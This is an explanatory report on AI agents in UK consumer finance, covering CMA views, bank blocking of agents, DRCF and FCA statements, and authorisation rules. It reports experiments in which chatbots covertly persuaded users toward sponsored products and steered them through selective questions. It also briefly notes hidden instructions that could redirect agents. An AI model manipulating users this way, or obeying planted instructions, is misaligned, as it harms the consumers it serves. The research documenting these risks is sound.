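Agents could help consumers, who often stay on bad deals because finding better ones takes time. In *Agentic AI and consumers*, the Competition and Markets Authority suggests that an agent could watch the market continuously, switch providers within limits the customer sets, flag unused subscriptions and warn of price rises. It expects this to especially benefit households with little time or confidence, who find these tasks hardest.

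The authority presents these as possibilities and does not estimate how much money people would save. The experiments offer some indirect support, since agents looked at more products than people did and could find nearly the best deal when the search results were good. An agent may not need to find the best deal to help. If it moved the saver's £10,000 from an account paying 1% to one paying 3.8%, the saver would gain £280 a year, compared with £300 from the best account at 4%. For savings, rare but serious mistakes matter more than the average quality of an agent's choices, because a single transfer to a fraudster could wipe out decades of such gains.

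The benefits also depend on whether people can change agents. The authority warns that customers may be locked in if they cannot take their data, preferences and the agent's memory to another provider. It also questions whether an agent will be a "faithful servant", because the company behind it may earn more by steering customers to products that suit them less.

### Steering customers towards a sponsor's product

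*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well such steering works on people. In two experiments, 2,012 regular eBook readers chose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick one of these about 20% of the time. Each chatbot ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2.

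Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. Their detection score was the share of those books that were actually sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
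| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Persuasion in conversation had a far bigger effect than placement. The labels and warning made little difference, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Hidden persuasion was less effective but still worked much better than placement alone. The results were similar for all five models.

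The chatbots promoted the books because the researchers told them to, so the experiment shows what a provider could do but not whether any provider does it. Choosing a free book is also a much smaller decision than choosing where to keep £10,000. The sponsored books were picked at random, so they were no worse than the others on average, and the researchers did not measure what happens when the sponsor's product is a bad deal.

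An assistant can also steer people through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this with simulated customers. For example, if a bank that pays the assistant's provider offers an account with instant access but a poor rate, the assistant could ask the saver about access and never mention interest. The saver's answers would be honest and the recommendation would follow from them, but the saver could still end up with the wrong account. A label on the final recommendation would not reveal that the choice of questions had shaped it.

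Users can partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that an instruction of about thirty tokens (word fragments) removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested, although harmful sponsored products remained a problem. The instruction helps only users who suspect a bias and know what to type.

There is less evidence about steering in products that people already use. In the 2026 Which? test, Copilot was asked about selling a home quickly and gave a paid link to a company that buys houses for cash, often below the market price. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, found that models often recommended their own maker's coding tool. Claude models favoured Claude Code and OpenAI's models favoured Codex, though some GPT models recommended Claude. The makers may have intended this, or the models may have learned the preference from their training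 data.

### The proposal for a duty of loyalty

In August 2026, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University, argued that companies should have a legal duty to put the interests of an agent's user first. Disclosure alone is not enough, they say, because customers cannot see the options an agent rejected or how it weighed them. The weak effect of labels in the book experiment supports this. The duty would fall on the companies that develop and deploy the agent, and only for tasks the user has delegated to it. They would have to:

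- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions;
- prevent the agent from steering users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the user's interests;
- use data from the task for other purposes only with informed consent;
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

Genasci Smith and colleagues' main example is Amazon's shopping agent, which can also buy from other shops' websites. Amazon has a reason to favour its own products and advertisers, and according to their brief, Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs these against alternatives. This is a conflict of interest, but they did not measure whether the agent's recommendations are biased.

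A duty of loyalty would also be hard to define. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), which makes a similar proposal, accepts that a loyal agent might have to refuse some requests, which could interfere with users' freedom to decide for themselves. Asking for consent more often would also make an agent less convenient, so the Stanford proposal limits this to actions with serious consequences.

The brief is about US law and says the duty would need new legislation. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority says that an agent that steers or misleads consumers against their economic interests is already likely to break consumer law. Detecting such conduct is the harder problem. If an agent puts the saver's £10,000 in a partner bank at 3.5% when another pays 4%, the saver loses £50 a year and may never know. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that private lawsuits would therefore not be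 enough, and want companies to report serious incidents to a regulator.

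## Banks block agents and regulators warn developers, October to November 2026

Most of the tests of AI agents took place in mock shops and simulated markets. In October 2026 large US banks found agents in their customers' real accounts and began to block them. By early November five of the biggest British lenders were keeping agents out too. UK regulators expected several personal AI agents to launch soon and issued two joint warnings, on 30 October and 16 November.

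### US banks find agents in customers' accounts

On 24 September, Revell (2026) reported in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud* that a coalition of global banks thought AI shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. The banks feared that the technology would develop faster than consumer protections and industry standards.

On 23 October, Hale (2026) reported in *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* that US banks had found agents in customers' accounts that they had not vetted. Some agents had tried to make transactions that breached the banks' policies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*. Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026) lists Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi among the banks that restricted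 outside tools.

Some customers had given the agents their bank passwords. With a password, an agent can log in to a bank's website, read the balance and click buttons much as a person does. Because the password is correct, the bank has to look for other signs that software is typing it, such as unusual speed.

A password also gives an agent more access than it may need. If the saver with £10,000 wants an agent only to check the account's interest rate, the login that shows the rate also gives the agent access to transfers. Unless the bank makes a further check before a payment, only the agent's own behaviour stops it from moving the money. Abdullahi (2026), in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*, describes the dispute as one about credentials and permissions as well as financial data.

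Banks can avoid this problem by building a separate connection for other companies' software that lets an agent see a balance but not move money. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026) reports that US banks were weighing such read-only access against the risks of letting agents start payments.

The banks' main fear was that an agent would do something its user had not asked for. But a bank can't easily tell when this has happened, because the customer typed the instructions into another company's app. An attempted payment that broke the bank's policy may have been what the customer wanted. The detections are good evidence that people had begun to use agents in this way, but not of how many did so or how many lost money.

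The FCA was already planning a framework that would give banks some of the missing information. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026), published on 19 October, says it would cover an agent's identity, the authority its user has delegated to it, who is accountable and how the agent carries out its instructions. The plan resembles the "trusted framework" Mills had proposed in July. The framework was still only a plan when the US banks acted, so a bank that wanted to control agents in the meantime had to use its own methods.

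### How UK financial firms use agents themselves

On 26 October the Bank of England and the FCA published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), their fourth survey of AI in the industry. It covers the AI that firms run, not customers' own agents. The regulators received responses from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Of these, 105 completed the full survey, which had the detailed questions about agents.

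According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of responding firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators warned against comparing these figures directly because the survey's scope and respondents had changed.

Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. The survey took a broad view of what an agent does, so firms could count systems that only helped staff reach decisions. The most common types were coding agents and agents for general office productivity.

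The regulators also asked how much the agents could do without a person. Firms could report more than one level.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

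The 2% is about two firms. Many of the systems at the first level would not be agents under the DRCF's definition, so the 80% probably overstates how many firms had agents. The 46% is a better guide to how many firms let AI take actions, although some of those systems may be closer to traditional automation.

Few firms let agents deal with customers or their money. DIGIT reports that 16% used agents for automated communication with customers, or 34% including plans for the coming year. No more than 9% used or planned to use them for any of the most sensitive tasks, such as making trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. Banks that refused to let customers' agents make payments mostly did not yet trust their own agents to make them either.

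The survey covered a small fraction of the firms that the FCA regulates, and the regulators described the results as evidence about the participants, not a comprehensive assessment of the industry. Firms that use more AI may have been more willing to complete a long questionnaire about it. The 80% figure also excludes 91 of the 196 respondents. If none of those 91 had any agents, the share across all respondents would be 43%. The true share in the sample is probably between the two.

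AI use was also concentrated, with ten firms accounting for 43% of all reported AI systems and almost half of firms reporting ten or fewer, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). About 31% of systems were in operations and IT, up from around 22% in 2024, and no other area had more than 11%.

DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the full survey had firmwide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. Similar shares reported periodic reviews and tests for data leaks. Firms without these checks could easily miss the changes to suppliers' models that Mills had warned about.

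### Firms depend on AI they do not know well

Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the survey, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. They provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, meaning the most important to the business, up from 35% in 2024.

Wraight notes that the number of these important systems had grown, but their share of the total had fallen from 16% to about 7% in two years. The total number of reported systems must therefore have more than doubled. Firms seem to have added many minor uses of AI and a smaller number of important ones, and to have bought more than half of the important ones from third parties.

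While 77% of firms reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had built, only 24% said the same of systems from suppliers, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A contract may let a bank recover money after a failure, but it does not help the bank predict how an agent will treat an unusual request or explain to a customer why the agent refused one.

Some of the firms' other answers reflect this difficulty. On governance, 54% found it hard to apply their model risk management principles to suppliers' models, and 49% found it hard to oversee systems that a third party provided or had materially influenced. Concern about information security and operational resilience was the most common major constraint on buying AI, cited by 40% of firms, and 34% cited limited transparency.

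Dependence on the same suppliers also means that many firms could fail together. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. About 40% of respondents rated dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one within three years. DIGIT reports that more respondents, 57%, saw a high or severe risk of AI-related cyber threats being exploited at scale, and 80% expected one within three years.

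The Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle under the critical third parties regime, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The financial regulators were due to start overseeing the four designated companies on 13 July 2026. The regime could help if a cloud provider went down, but it would do little about an agent that stayed online and gave customers bad answers.

The trade body techUK was less worried about the same dependence. In a report on 25 November, it argued that UK finance can be "sovereign" without owning its technology, and that capability, control and choice matter more than ownership. This is reasonable in that few banks could build a leading AI model. But control requires some understanding of the system, and only about a quarter of firms claimed deep knowledge of what they had bought.

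### The regulators' joint statement of 30 October

Four days after the survey, the FCA and the other members of the DRCF issued a joint statement on AI agents that work for consumers, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). The four regulators said they were preparing for these personal agents to become more widely available in the UK, and described what each was doing and how they would work together.

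The regulators' main message was that existing law already applies to AI agents. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), which draws on a report in CIO magazine, lists the relevant areas as competition, consumer and data protection law, online safety, financial services, payments and cyber security. The regulators added that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

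This sentence means that a bank whose agent misleads a customer cannot defend itself by saying that the agent chose the words.

The joint statement is less helpful when several companies are involved. The provider of the saver's app is the most obvious candidate for the organisation that "deploys" the agent, but the saver switched it on and set its goal. The principle that autonomy does not reduce a company's responsibility also creates no new duties. If a provider had no duty to give suitable financial recommendations before it launched an agent, that duty would have to come from the law on regulated activities or from one of the other areas on the list.

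### Agents that pay and tools that only read

The products companies were bringing to consumers differed in how much they could do. Meta's Muse agent can shop and pay bills for its user, and Meta earns fees from transactions. Personal finance tools from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly only read account data.

With a read-only tool, the saver would still have to open the new account and request the transfer, which takes effort but gives them a chance to notice a mistake. The tool can still do harm, for example by recommending an unsuitable account or exposing their spending history.

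When an agent also makes the payment, the saver loses the chance to check its choice first. Transaction fees add a conflict of interest, because a provider that earns money when its agent buys something earns nothing if the best choice is to buy nothing or keep the existing product. The book experiment showed how effective steering buyers can be, though the conflict does not mean that Muse gives biased recommendations.

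It is unclear whether people in the UK could already use Muse in mid-November. In a blog post of 17 November, *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) wrote of "the arrival of AI agents like Muse" but also warned the government against waiting for such agents to arrive. In a letter to ministers the day before, the regulators reportedly said that several personal agents were about to launch.

### British banks keep agents out

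On 8 November the Telegraph reported that Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide and NatWest were keeping AI agents out of customers' accounts, and that no agents had yet been seen in UK accounts. The British lenders were therefore acting as a precaution, whereas the US banks were reacting to agents they had found.

The lack of sightings is only moderately reassuring, because an agent that logs in with a customer's password can look like the customer, and banks may miss some of them. But US banks had detected agents, and reports of this gave British banks good reason to look for them too. Most likely, few people in the UK had yet let agents log in this way.

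One reason for a bank to block agents is that it cannot control them. It can test its own app and decide which payments need an extra check, but it cannot test every agent a customer might use or know when an agent's provider has changed the model. A fraudster could also hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. Some models resist this much better than others, and a bank that allows agents cannot decide which model its customers use.

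Banks also have a strong reason to block agents if they expect to be liable for other companies' errors. If an agent sends £10,000 to the wrong account, the customer may ask the bank for the money back, even though the bank had no part in the mistake. How the law treats such a payment depends partly on what the customer authorised, which is hard to establish when the instruction came from software.

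Banks also stand to lose cheap deposits. The old bank pays the saver £100 a year on £10,000 at 1%. To match a rival at 4%, it would have to pay £400. Across the £300 billion in low-interest UK accounts, each extra percentage point of interest would cost banks £3 billion a year. Agents could affect banks without moving all of this money, because banks might raise their rates to keep it.

### The competition argument against blocking

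That last reason is also the basis of the case against the banks. A bank that can block agents from moving deposits elsewhere can protect itself from competition without offering a better rate. Small banks with good rates would also lose out, since agents could bring them customers who would never have found them otherwise.

A bank could also block outside agents and then launch its own. Its customers would get some of the convenience, but the bank would have little reason to let its agent move their savings to a competitor.

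The banks can fairly reply that the security risks are real whatever their motives, and the detections in the US support this. These risks give a bank good reason to stop customers from handing over passwords that allow unlimited transfers, but much less reason to refuse a secure connection that only reads a balance, or one that limits an agent to transfers between accounts in the customer's own name. If a bank refused these connections too, it would be reasonable to suspect that it was worried about its deposits.

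Outside banking, Amazon has blocked shopping agents from its main site and United Airlines has banned transactions by unauthorised AI bots, according to KBY Technologies, which cites The Register. Walmart has instead invited other companies' agents in through its own gateway. A gateway lets a company identify each agent, set limits on it and decide which agents to admit. A bank with a gateway could therefore still favour agents that were less likely to move deposits elsewhere.

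More agents would not necessarily improve competition. If savers' agents took the first offer or favoured certain positions on a page, as agents often did in tests, banks might compete on speed or placement instead of raising their rates. That is a reason to test agents before giving them wide access, but not a good reason to let each bank decide alone, since the bank has money at stake.

### The letter to ministers of 16 November

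Eight days after the Telegraph's report, the four regulators in the DRCF (2026) published a joint letter about personal AI agents. They addressed it to the Chancellor, the ministers responsible for digital policy and for business, and the Minister for AI. They wrote to tell ministers how they were coordinating their work and what they expected from companies that bring agents to market.

The regulators saw benefits, especially from agents that help people save money on everyday purchases, but complained about how some developers had prepared for launch. They wrote that some firms had talked to them early and constructively, but that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted by Loosemore). Loosemore gives Meta's Muse as an example of a personal AI agent, but this does not mean the regulators were referring to Meta.

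The phrase "across the relevant regulators" suggests one way this could happen. A company might discuss privacy with the data protection regulator and never ask the FCA whether its agent needs authorisation to make payments. Developers of general-purpose agents may not think of themselves as financial companies, particularly if paying bills is one of dozens of things their agents do.

KBY Technologies summarises the rest of the letter from accounts by the newsletter Resultsense and the legal publisher LexisNexis. The regulators named three risks that companies must address:

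- fraud and scams;
- sharing of personal data in ways that users would not expect;
- misleading recommendations, decisions or information.

Before launch, companies must meet their legal obligations, including checking whether they need authorisation or registration. They must assess the risks, put safeguards in place, and make sure users stay in control and clearly understand what can go wrong. They must repeat the assessment when they change the product, and keep talking to the regulators after launch.

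Agents must also not undermine the resilience of the systems they connect to. Even agents that work correctly can do this by sending too many requests. If a million customers' agents each checked a balance once an hour, a bank would receive 24 million requests a day, or nearly 280 every second, most of them for information that had not changed. People check their accounts less often, and not all of them do so overnight.

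The letter also addressed companies, such as banks and telecoms firms, that make commercial deals with agent providers. The regulators told them to engage early as well, and said their obligations to customers continue when those customers act through an agent. Blocking agents may reduce a bank's exposure to their mistakes, but a bank that works with one is still responsible for the customer.

The regulators announced no new rule in the letter, and a letter to ministers cannot change who is liable for a loss, so KBY Technologies overstates its effect in saying that it "moves liability to the deployer". The letter makes it harder for a company to claim later that it had not known the rules applied. The regulators also said they would not hesitate to use their powers, though they would first have to show that a company had broken one of the laws they enforce.

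The same article predicts that the first enforcement will come from the data protection regulator. That is plausible, because an agent can misuse personal data as soon as a user connects an email or bank account, before it makes any payment. Financial cases may take longer, since the FCA may first have to establish that the agent's activity needed authorisation.

The regulators can press developers to come forward, but they cannot set policy for the government's own services. Loosemore said he knew of no senior figure in government who had published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. A mistake there could be more serious than a bad purchase, and he did not want the standards for public services to be a by-product of those for shopping. The FCA published its own expectations for financial services on 24 November, eight days after the letter.

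## What the FCA published on 24 November 2026

On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* for firms, as an ordinary web page in the innovation section of its website. The regulators had said in October that existing law already covers AI agents, and the page applies that message to financial services. The FCA's one-line summary describes the contents as "our expectations".

Journalists described the FCA's publication in different ways. Albu called it guidance, O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*, called it a statement, and Professional Adviser called it an update that reminded firms of their obligations. The wording matters a little because "guidance" has a particular meaning in financial regulation.

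### What the FCA told each audience

The FCA began with general points, saying that firms were moving from experimenting with agents to deploying them, and that agents could give people better access to financial tools and support competition and growth. According to Albu, the FCA's main concern was agents that go beyond providing information and act "at speed and scale". The company behind such an agent must work out which of its activities need authorisation and consider whether its systems and those of its commercial partners can withstand disruption.

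Albu reports that the FCA also wants AI providers to explain, clearly and consistently, how far users can rely on a model's financial information and advice. These disclaimers should be proportionate and backed by operational safeguards. A disclaimer alone does little once an agent can act. Printing "this is not financial advice" next to a button that moves the saver's £10,000 would not make the saver any safer.

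The FCA also said that firms it already regulates remain responsible for the AI they use and should prepare for customers who use AI agents to deal with them.

The FCA advised both technology providers and social media platforms to look at what their agents actually do, whatever the company calls itself. The activities that may need authorisation range from payment services to financial advice. Including social media platforms makes sense because Meta, which owns several, also makes the Muse agent.

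Stan reported that the FCA wanted to guard against scams and make sure that consumers get support and redress. In a post on X the same day, the FCA said the page was for firms that develop and deploy "personal AI agents". This term is narrower than the "agentic AI products" in the FCA's summary and suggests that consumers' agents were the more urgent concern.

### The page's legal status

The FCA's rules bind authorised firms, but its guidance does not bind anyone. The Financial Services and Markets Act normally requires the FCA to consult before it makes a rule, and usually also before it gives firms in general guidance about the rules they have to follow. The Act defines guidance broadly, as information and advice, so Albu's use of "guidance" is reasonable in the everyday sense. But the FCA presented the page as a set of expectations, not as formal guidance.

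The page therefore creates no new duty. The FCA would have to show that a company had broken a rule or a law before penalising it. A court could also disagree with the FCA about where the perimeter lies. A customer who lost money could not win a claim just by showing that the company had ignored the page.

An authorised firm that ignored what the FCA published would still be taking a risk. The Consumer Duty covers foreseeable harm, and harm is easier to foresee after the regulator has described it in public. Suppose a bank never considered how to check what a customer had allowed an agent to do, and then sent £10,000 to a fraudster on the agent's instructions. The bank would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because the FCA raised that problem on 24 November.

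The FCA may also be preparing to act on AI more generally. Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect supervision and enforcement to follow the failings the FCA found at more than 200 financial companies. But the FCA may choose to work with those companies instead of penalising them.

FCA rules mostly bind authorised firms, so if a technology company does not need a licence, there may be no FCA rule behind the expectation about disclaimers. The warning about authorisation has much more force because it rests on an Act of Parliament, and the FCA said it would use its powers, if necessary, against companies that offer regulated services without permission.

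Formal guidance also gives firms protection that the page mostly does not. If a firm follows guidance in the circumstances it was written for, the FCA will generally treat the firm as having complied with the relevant rule. Firms can only follow guidance that describes what to do, and on some of the hardest points the FCA asked them questions instead.

The table separates the kinds of statement on the page.

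| Kind of statement | Example | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation | It may commit a crime by operating without a licence |
| Expectation of authorised firms | Understand how much autonomy an AI system has, and control its risks | The FCA may treat this as evidence that the firm broke an existing rule |
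| Expectation of AI providers | Give clear disclaimers, with safeguards behind them | An unregulated provider may face no FCA penalty, but could break consumer law |
| Question for firms | Is it appropriate to accept a payment that an AI agent has ordered? | The firm has still made a choice, and may be liable for the result |

### How a product can grow into regulation

The FCA warned that some agents will need authorisation at launch and that others will, in Stan's words, "grow into needing it later". Whether a company falls within the regulatory perimeter depends on what it does, so changing its product can change whether it needs authorisation.

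Suppose the saver's app launches in January as a list of savings rates. In March the company lets users connect their bank accounts. In June the app starts to recommend an account to each user, and in September it adds a button that applies for the account and transfers the money. Any of these changes could bring the company within the perimeter, depending on the details. The changes may not seem major to the developers, who might release new features every week.

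An agent's behaviour can also change without anyone adding a feature. A new model may recommend an account where the old one only explained the options. An agent with memory may accumulate information about the saver over the year, so its answer to the same question becomes more personal. The FCA acknowledged that the legal questions are complex, especially where a language model relies on personalised context.

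Business Quarter notes that a company may need to revise its assessment as it extends a product. In practice, the company would have to check the legal position before each significant release, as many already do for security. Leaving this until a feature is finished would be risky, because an application for authorisation can take months and the company cannot lawfully carry on the regulated activity while it waits. It would have to hold the feature back or find an authorised firm to provide that part of the service.

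According to Albu, the FCA plans to keep assessing services that companies deliver through agents, including how they change over time. It can do this fairly easily for authorised firms, which it already supervises. A company outside the perimeter has no general duty to tell the FCA about a new feature, so the FCA would have to notice the change itself, hear about it from someone else, or rely on the company to volunteer the information. In their 16 November letter to ministers, the four DRCF regulators complained that some developers were not volunteering such information.

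### Help for companies and the Agentic Policy Sprint

The FCA is directing technology providers to its innovation and pre-application services, where they can work out their responsibilities before launching. Besides the AI Lab, it runs a Regulatory Sandbox, where firms test ideas in a controlled environment, and Innovation Pathways, which help firms understand how regulation applies to their plans.

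The FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026), a blog post from 17 November, reports that 37% of applications to these services involved AI, up from 31% in 2025. Of the firms that used the services, 92% were doing so for the first time. This suggests that the services reach newcomers, who are likely to know least about financial regulation. About a third of applications crossed the usual boundaries between sectors. An agent that recommends savings accounts and also pays bills would do the same.

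The FCA also announced an Agentic Policy Sprint for technology providers, financial firms and policymakers. According to Business Quarter, the sprint is meant to examine how autonomous systems can become part of the UK financial services market. The FCA had not set a date for the sprint when it published the page, but companies could already register their interest.

The FCA's *AI Sprint summary* (2025) describes an earlier sprint, held over two days in January 2025. The 115 participants, from industry, academia, regulators, technology providers and consumer organisations, worked in teams on how AI might develop in financial services over five years and what the FCA should do about it. The FCA published the summary on 23 April, about three months later. If the new sprint takes a similar course, firms will wait some time for results, which may be feedback for the FCA to consider rather than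 answers firms can use.

Press accounts of the new sprint do not mention consumer representatives among the participants. The FCA may still invite them, and leaving them out would be a mistake. Banks and technology companies each have a reason to want the other to pay for an agent's errors, and both would benefit if the customer paid instead.

The FCA plans to post regular updates on the page, which lets it respond faster than it could with formal guidance. But a firm that relies on the page should keep a dated copy, because the text may have changed by the time anyone questions the firm's decision.

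### Clearer rules or a reminder of old ones?

Early coverage came mainly from the trade press, which treated the page more as a set of obligations than as a change in policy. O'Hanlon stressed that insurers and other firms need to communicate transparently. Most of the detailed views from banks, advisers and lawyers date from before November, but they show what each group wanted the FCA to clarify.

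The financial industry had mostly asked for an explanation of how existing rules apply to AI. TheCityUK, which represents UK financial and professional services, told the Mills Review that its members wanted "targeted clarity" on particular uses, especially those involving unregulated technology providers. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, a 2026 document on the government's website, also favours technology-neutral rules and identifies applying them in practice as the difficulty.

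The page is of some use to companies. A start-up that builds a general-purpose agent may never have read the Regulated Activities Order, and can now quickly find the question it needs to ask. It cannot easily claim later that it thought the rules were only for banks. The point that a company may become subject to regulation as it grows is useful even to those that took legal advice at launch, because that advice may be out of date. The FCA also identifies specific decisions that a bank's executives can discuss, such as whether to accept payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls.

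Banks learned less, because the FCA left largely unanswered their question about how existing rules apply to agents. UK Finance, a trade association that represents 300 firms, had told the regulators in *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025) that the rules were a strong base but that their application to agents was unclear, especially on liability. A year later, the FCA asked firms to weigh the liabilities they might take on by accepting an agent's instructions.

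Financial advisers wanted fair competition with technology companies. In July Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and advisers, called for "a level playing field for regulated firms", Investment International reported. The FCA's insistence that technology companies need a licence for regulated activities partly meets this demand, but it does not resolve the argument about chatbots. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett disputes the FCA's published position that people who use general-purpose language models are not receiving regulated advice. The FCA acknowledges that personalised context makes the legal questions harder, but has not said how much personal detail would change the answer.

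In July the law firm Pinsent Masons argued that strong customer authentication was designed for payments that people start themselves and does not suit an agent that makes many payments on someone's behalf. The firm expected new rules on consent and a clear allocation of liability, but the FCA's page provides neither. The page also gives consumers no new way to get compensation, which matters most to people who use an unlicensed provider.

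The FCA can't settle all of this alone, because it can't change the regulatory perimeter and much of the law on payment liability is in legislation. It could fairly say that a web page was the wrong place to decide who pays for an agent's mistake. Retail Banker International reports a proposal to use an upcoming Treasury consultation to create a framework for payments by agents, covering liability, identity checks for agents and technical standards for authentication.

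But the FCA could have explained more within its existing powers, for instance by describing an agent that moves savings between two banks and saying which of the agent's actions it thinks need permission. Some of TheCityUK's members had asked for non-binding scenarios like this. Others wanted the FCA to clarify the rules only where there was evidence of a defined problem, because every firm can come to feel obliged to copy even an informal example.

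The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives firms that use AI examples of good and poor practice, as the FCA had promised. The FCA drew the examples from its supervision, its contact with industry and the AI Lab. On 30 November, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA wanted AI agents to have clear limits to protect consumers. The FCA revised *AI in financial services* the next day.

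## When an agent that advises, arranges or invests needs authorisation

On its November page, the FCA told companies to work out which of their agents' activities need authorisation. The legal test for investments, loans and insurance is in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 and the Regulated Activities Order. The FCA explains how it interprets the test in its Perimeter Guidance Manual (PERG), but only a court can settle a disputed case.

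### The legal test

A company that is not exempt needs authorisation for something its AI agent does if all five of these conditions are met:

1. The product is a "specified investment". The list includes shares, fund units, insurance policies, consumer loans and bank deposits.
2. What the company does with that product is a "specified activity", such as advising on it or arranging its sale.
3. The company does this by way of business.
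4. It does so in the United Kingdom, which can be hard to judge for an overseas provider.
5. No exclusion in the Order applies.

The official note in ICLR's *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) Order 2001* (2001) defines a "regulated activity" by conditions on product, activity and business together. The type of company is irrelevant. Mills writes that the FCA can regulate an activity whether a bank, a technology firm "or even a dentist" carries it out.

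An activity needs authorisation only if it is regulated for the product involved. A bank deposit is a specified investment, but the rules on investment advice cover only securities, structured deposits (whose returns depend on something like a share index) and certain other investments. An ordinary savings account is none of these, so a company can recommend a particular cash account to the saver with £10,000 without permission to advise on investments.

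In its March 2026 perimeter report, the FCA took a similar view of savings platforms, which place customers' money with several banks. It said that running one is not in itself a regulated activity, although some ways of doing it may involve regulated activities. An agent that only moves cash between savings accounts is therefore more likely to need a payments licence than permission to give investment advice. If the agent suggests putting the £10,000 into a fund, it becomes more likely to need permission to give investment advice.

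A separate order, also published by ICLR, varies the business condition by activity. For most investment activities, the company must carry on the business of doing them, which the FCA interprets to mean that the activities must be a business in their own right. For insurance distribution, the company must receive some form of payment. The stricter condition for investments matters most for general-purpose chatbots, whose makers can say that investment advice is not their business.

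### Advice has two definitions

Article 53 of the Order, in *Part II Specified Activities*, defines advising on investments. The advice must be given to someone in their capacity as an investor, a potential investor or an agent for either, and must concern the merits of a transaction, such as buying, selling or holding a particular investment. Neither explaining how index funds work nor saying that shares have usually beaten cash over long periods meets this definition. The FCA's *Perimeter guidance on personal recommendations on retail investments* (2018) confirmed that activity unrelated to a specific product can fall outside article 53.

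Advice from an unauthorised company can be regulated even if it is not personal. For example, "This fund is good value and worth buying" can be regulated advice even if the company knows nothing about the person reading it.

For most authorised firms, the definition of regulated advice is narrower and covers only personal recommendations. The FCA's *PERG 8.30B Personal recommendations* defines these as recommendations that are made to an investor, concern a particular transaction, and are either presented as suitable for that investor or based on their circumstances. A recommendation made only to the public at large does not count.

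Suppose an authorised investment platform tells all its customers that a certain fund is a good buy. The platform has probably not given regulated advice, though other FCA rules apply to what it says. If an unauthorised AI company tells its users the same thing, it may need authorisation.

The difference exists because the UK had two definitions of advice. The definition in EU investment law required a personal recommendation, but the older British one did not. The UK government (2017) decided to use the narrower EU definition for regulated firms, so that they could help customers without worrying about giving advice by accident. It kept the wider definition for everyone else after hearing a concern that fraudsters might persuade people to buy risky investments while avoiding a personal recommendation, and that the FCA might then be unable to act.

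According to the FCA, the narrower definition applies to a firm only if it has permission for some regulated activity other than advising, so a firm with permission only to advise stays under the wider definition.

This complicates the authorised firms' complaint to Mills that AI companies can offer personal help that authorised firms cannot. Formally, an unauthorised company has less freedom than an authorised one to discuss particular investments. AI companies have an advantage because the FCA considers that general-purpose chatbots do not give regulated advice, and because authorised firms owe duties when they do give it.

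### Where targeted support fits

Since April 2026, authorised firms with the right permission have been able to offer a service for pensions and investments called targeted support. It lets a firm suggest products to a group of consumers with common characteristics, without assessing each person individually. For example, a firm might suggest the same simple fund to all customers who have more than £20,000 in cash and no investments.

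The FCA made the targeted support rules in its *Advice Guidance Boundary Review (Targeted Support) Instrument 2026* (2026), which also changed its complaints rules and perimeter guidance. Targeted support is a regulated activity, so an unauthorised technology company cannot use it to avoid getting a licence.

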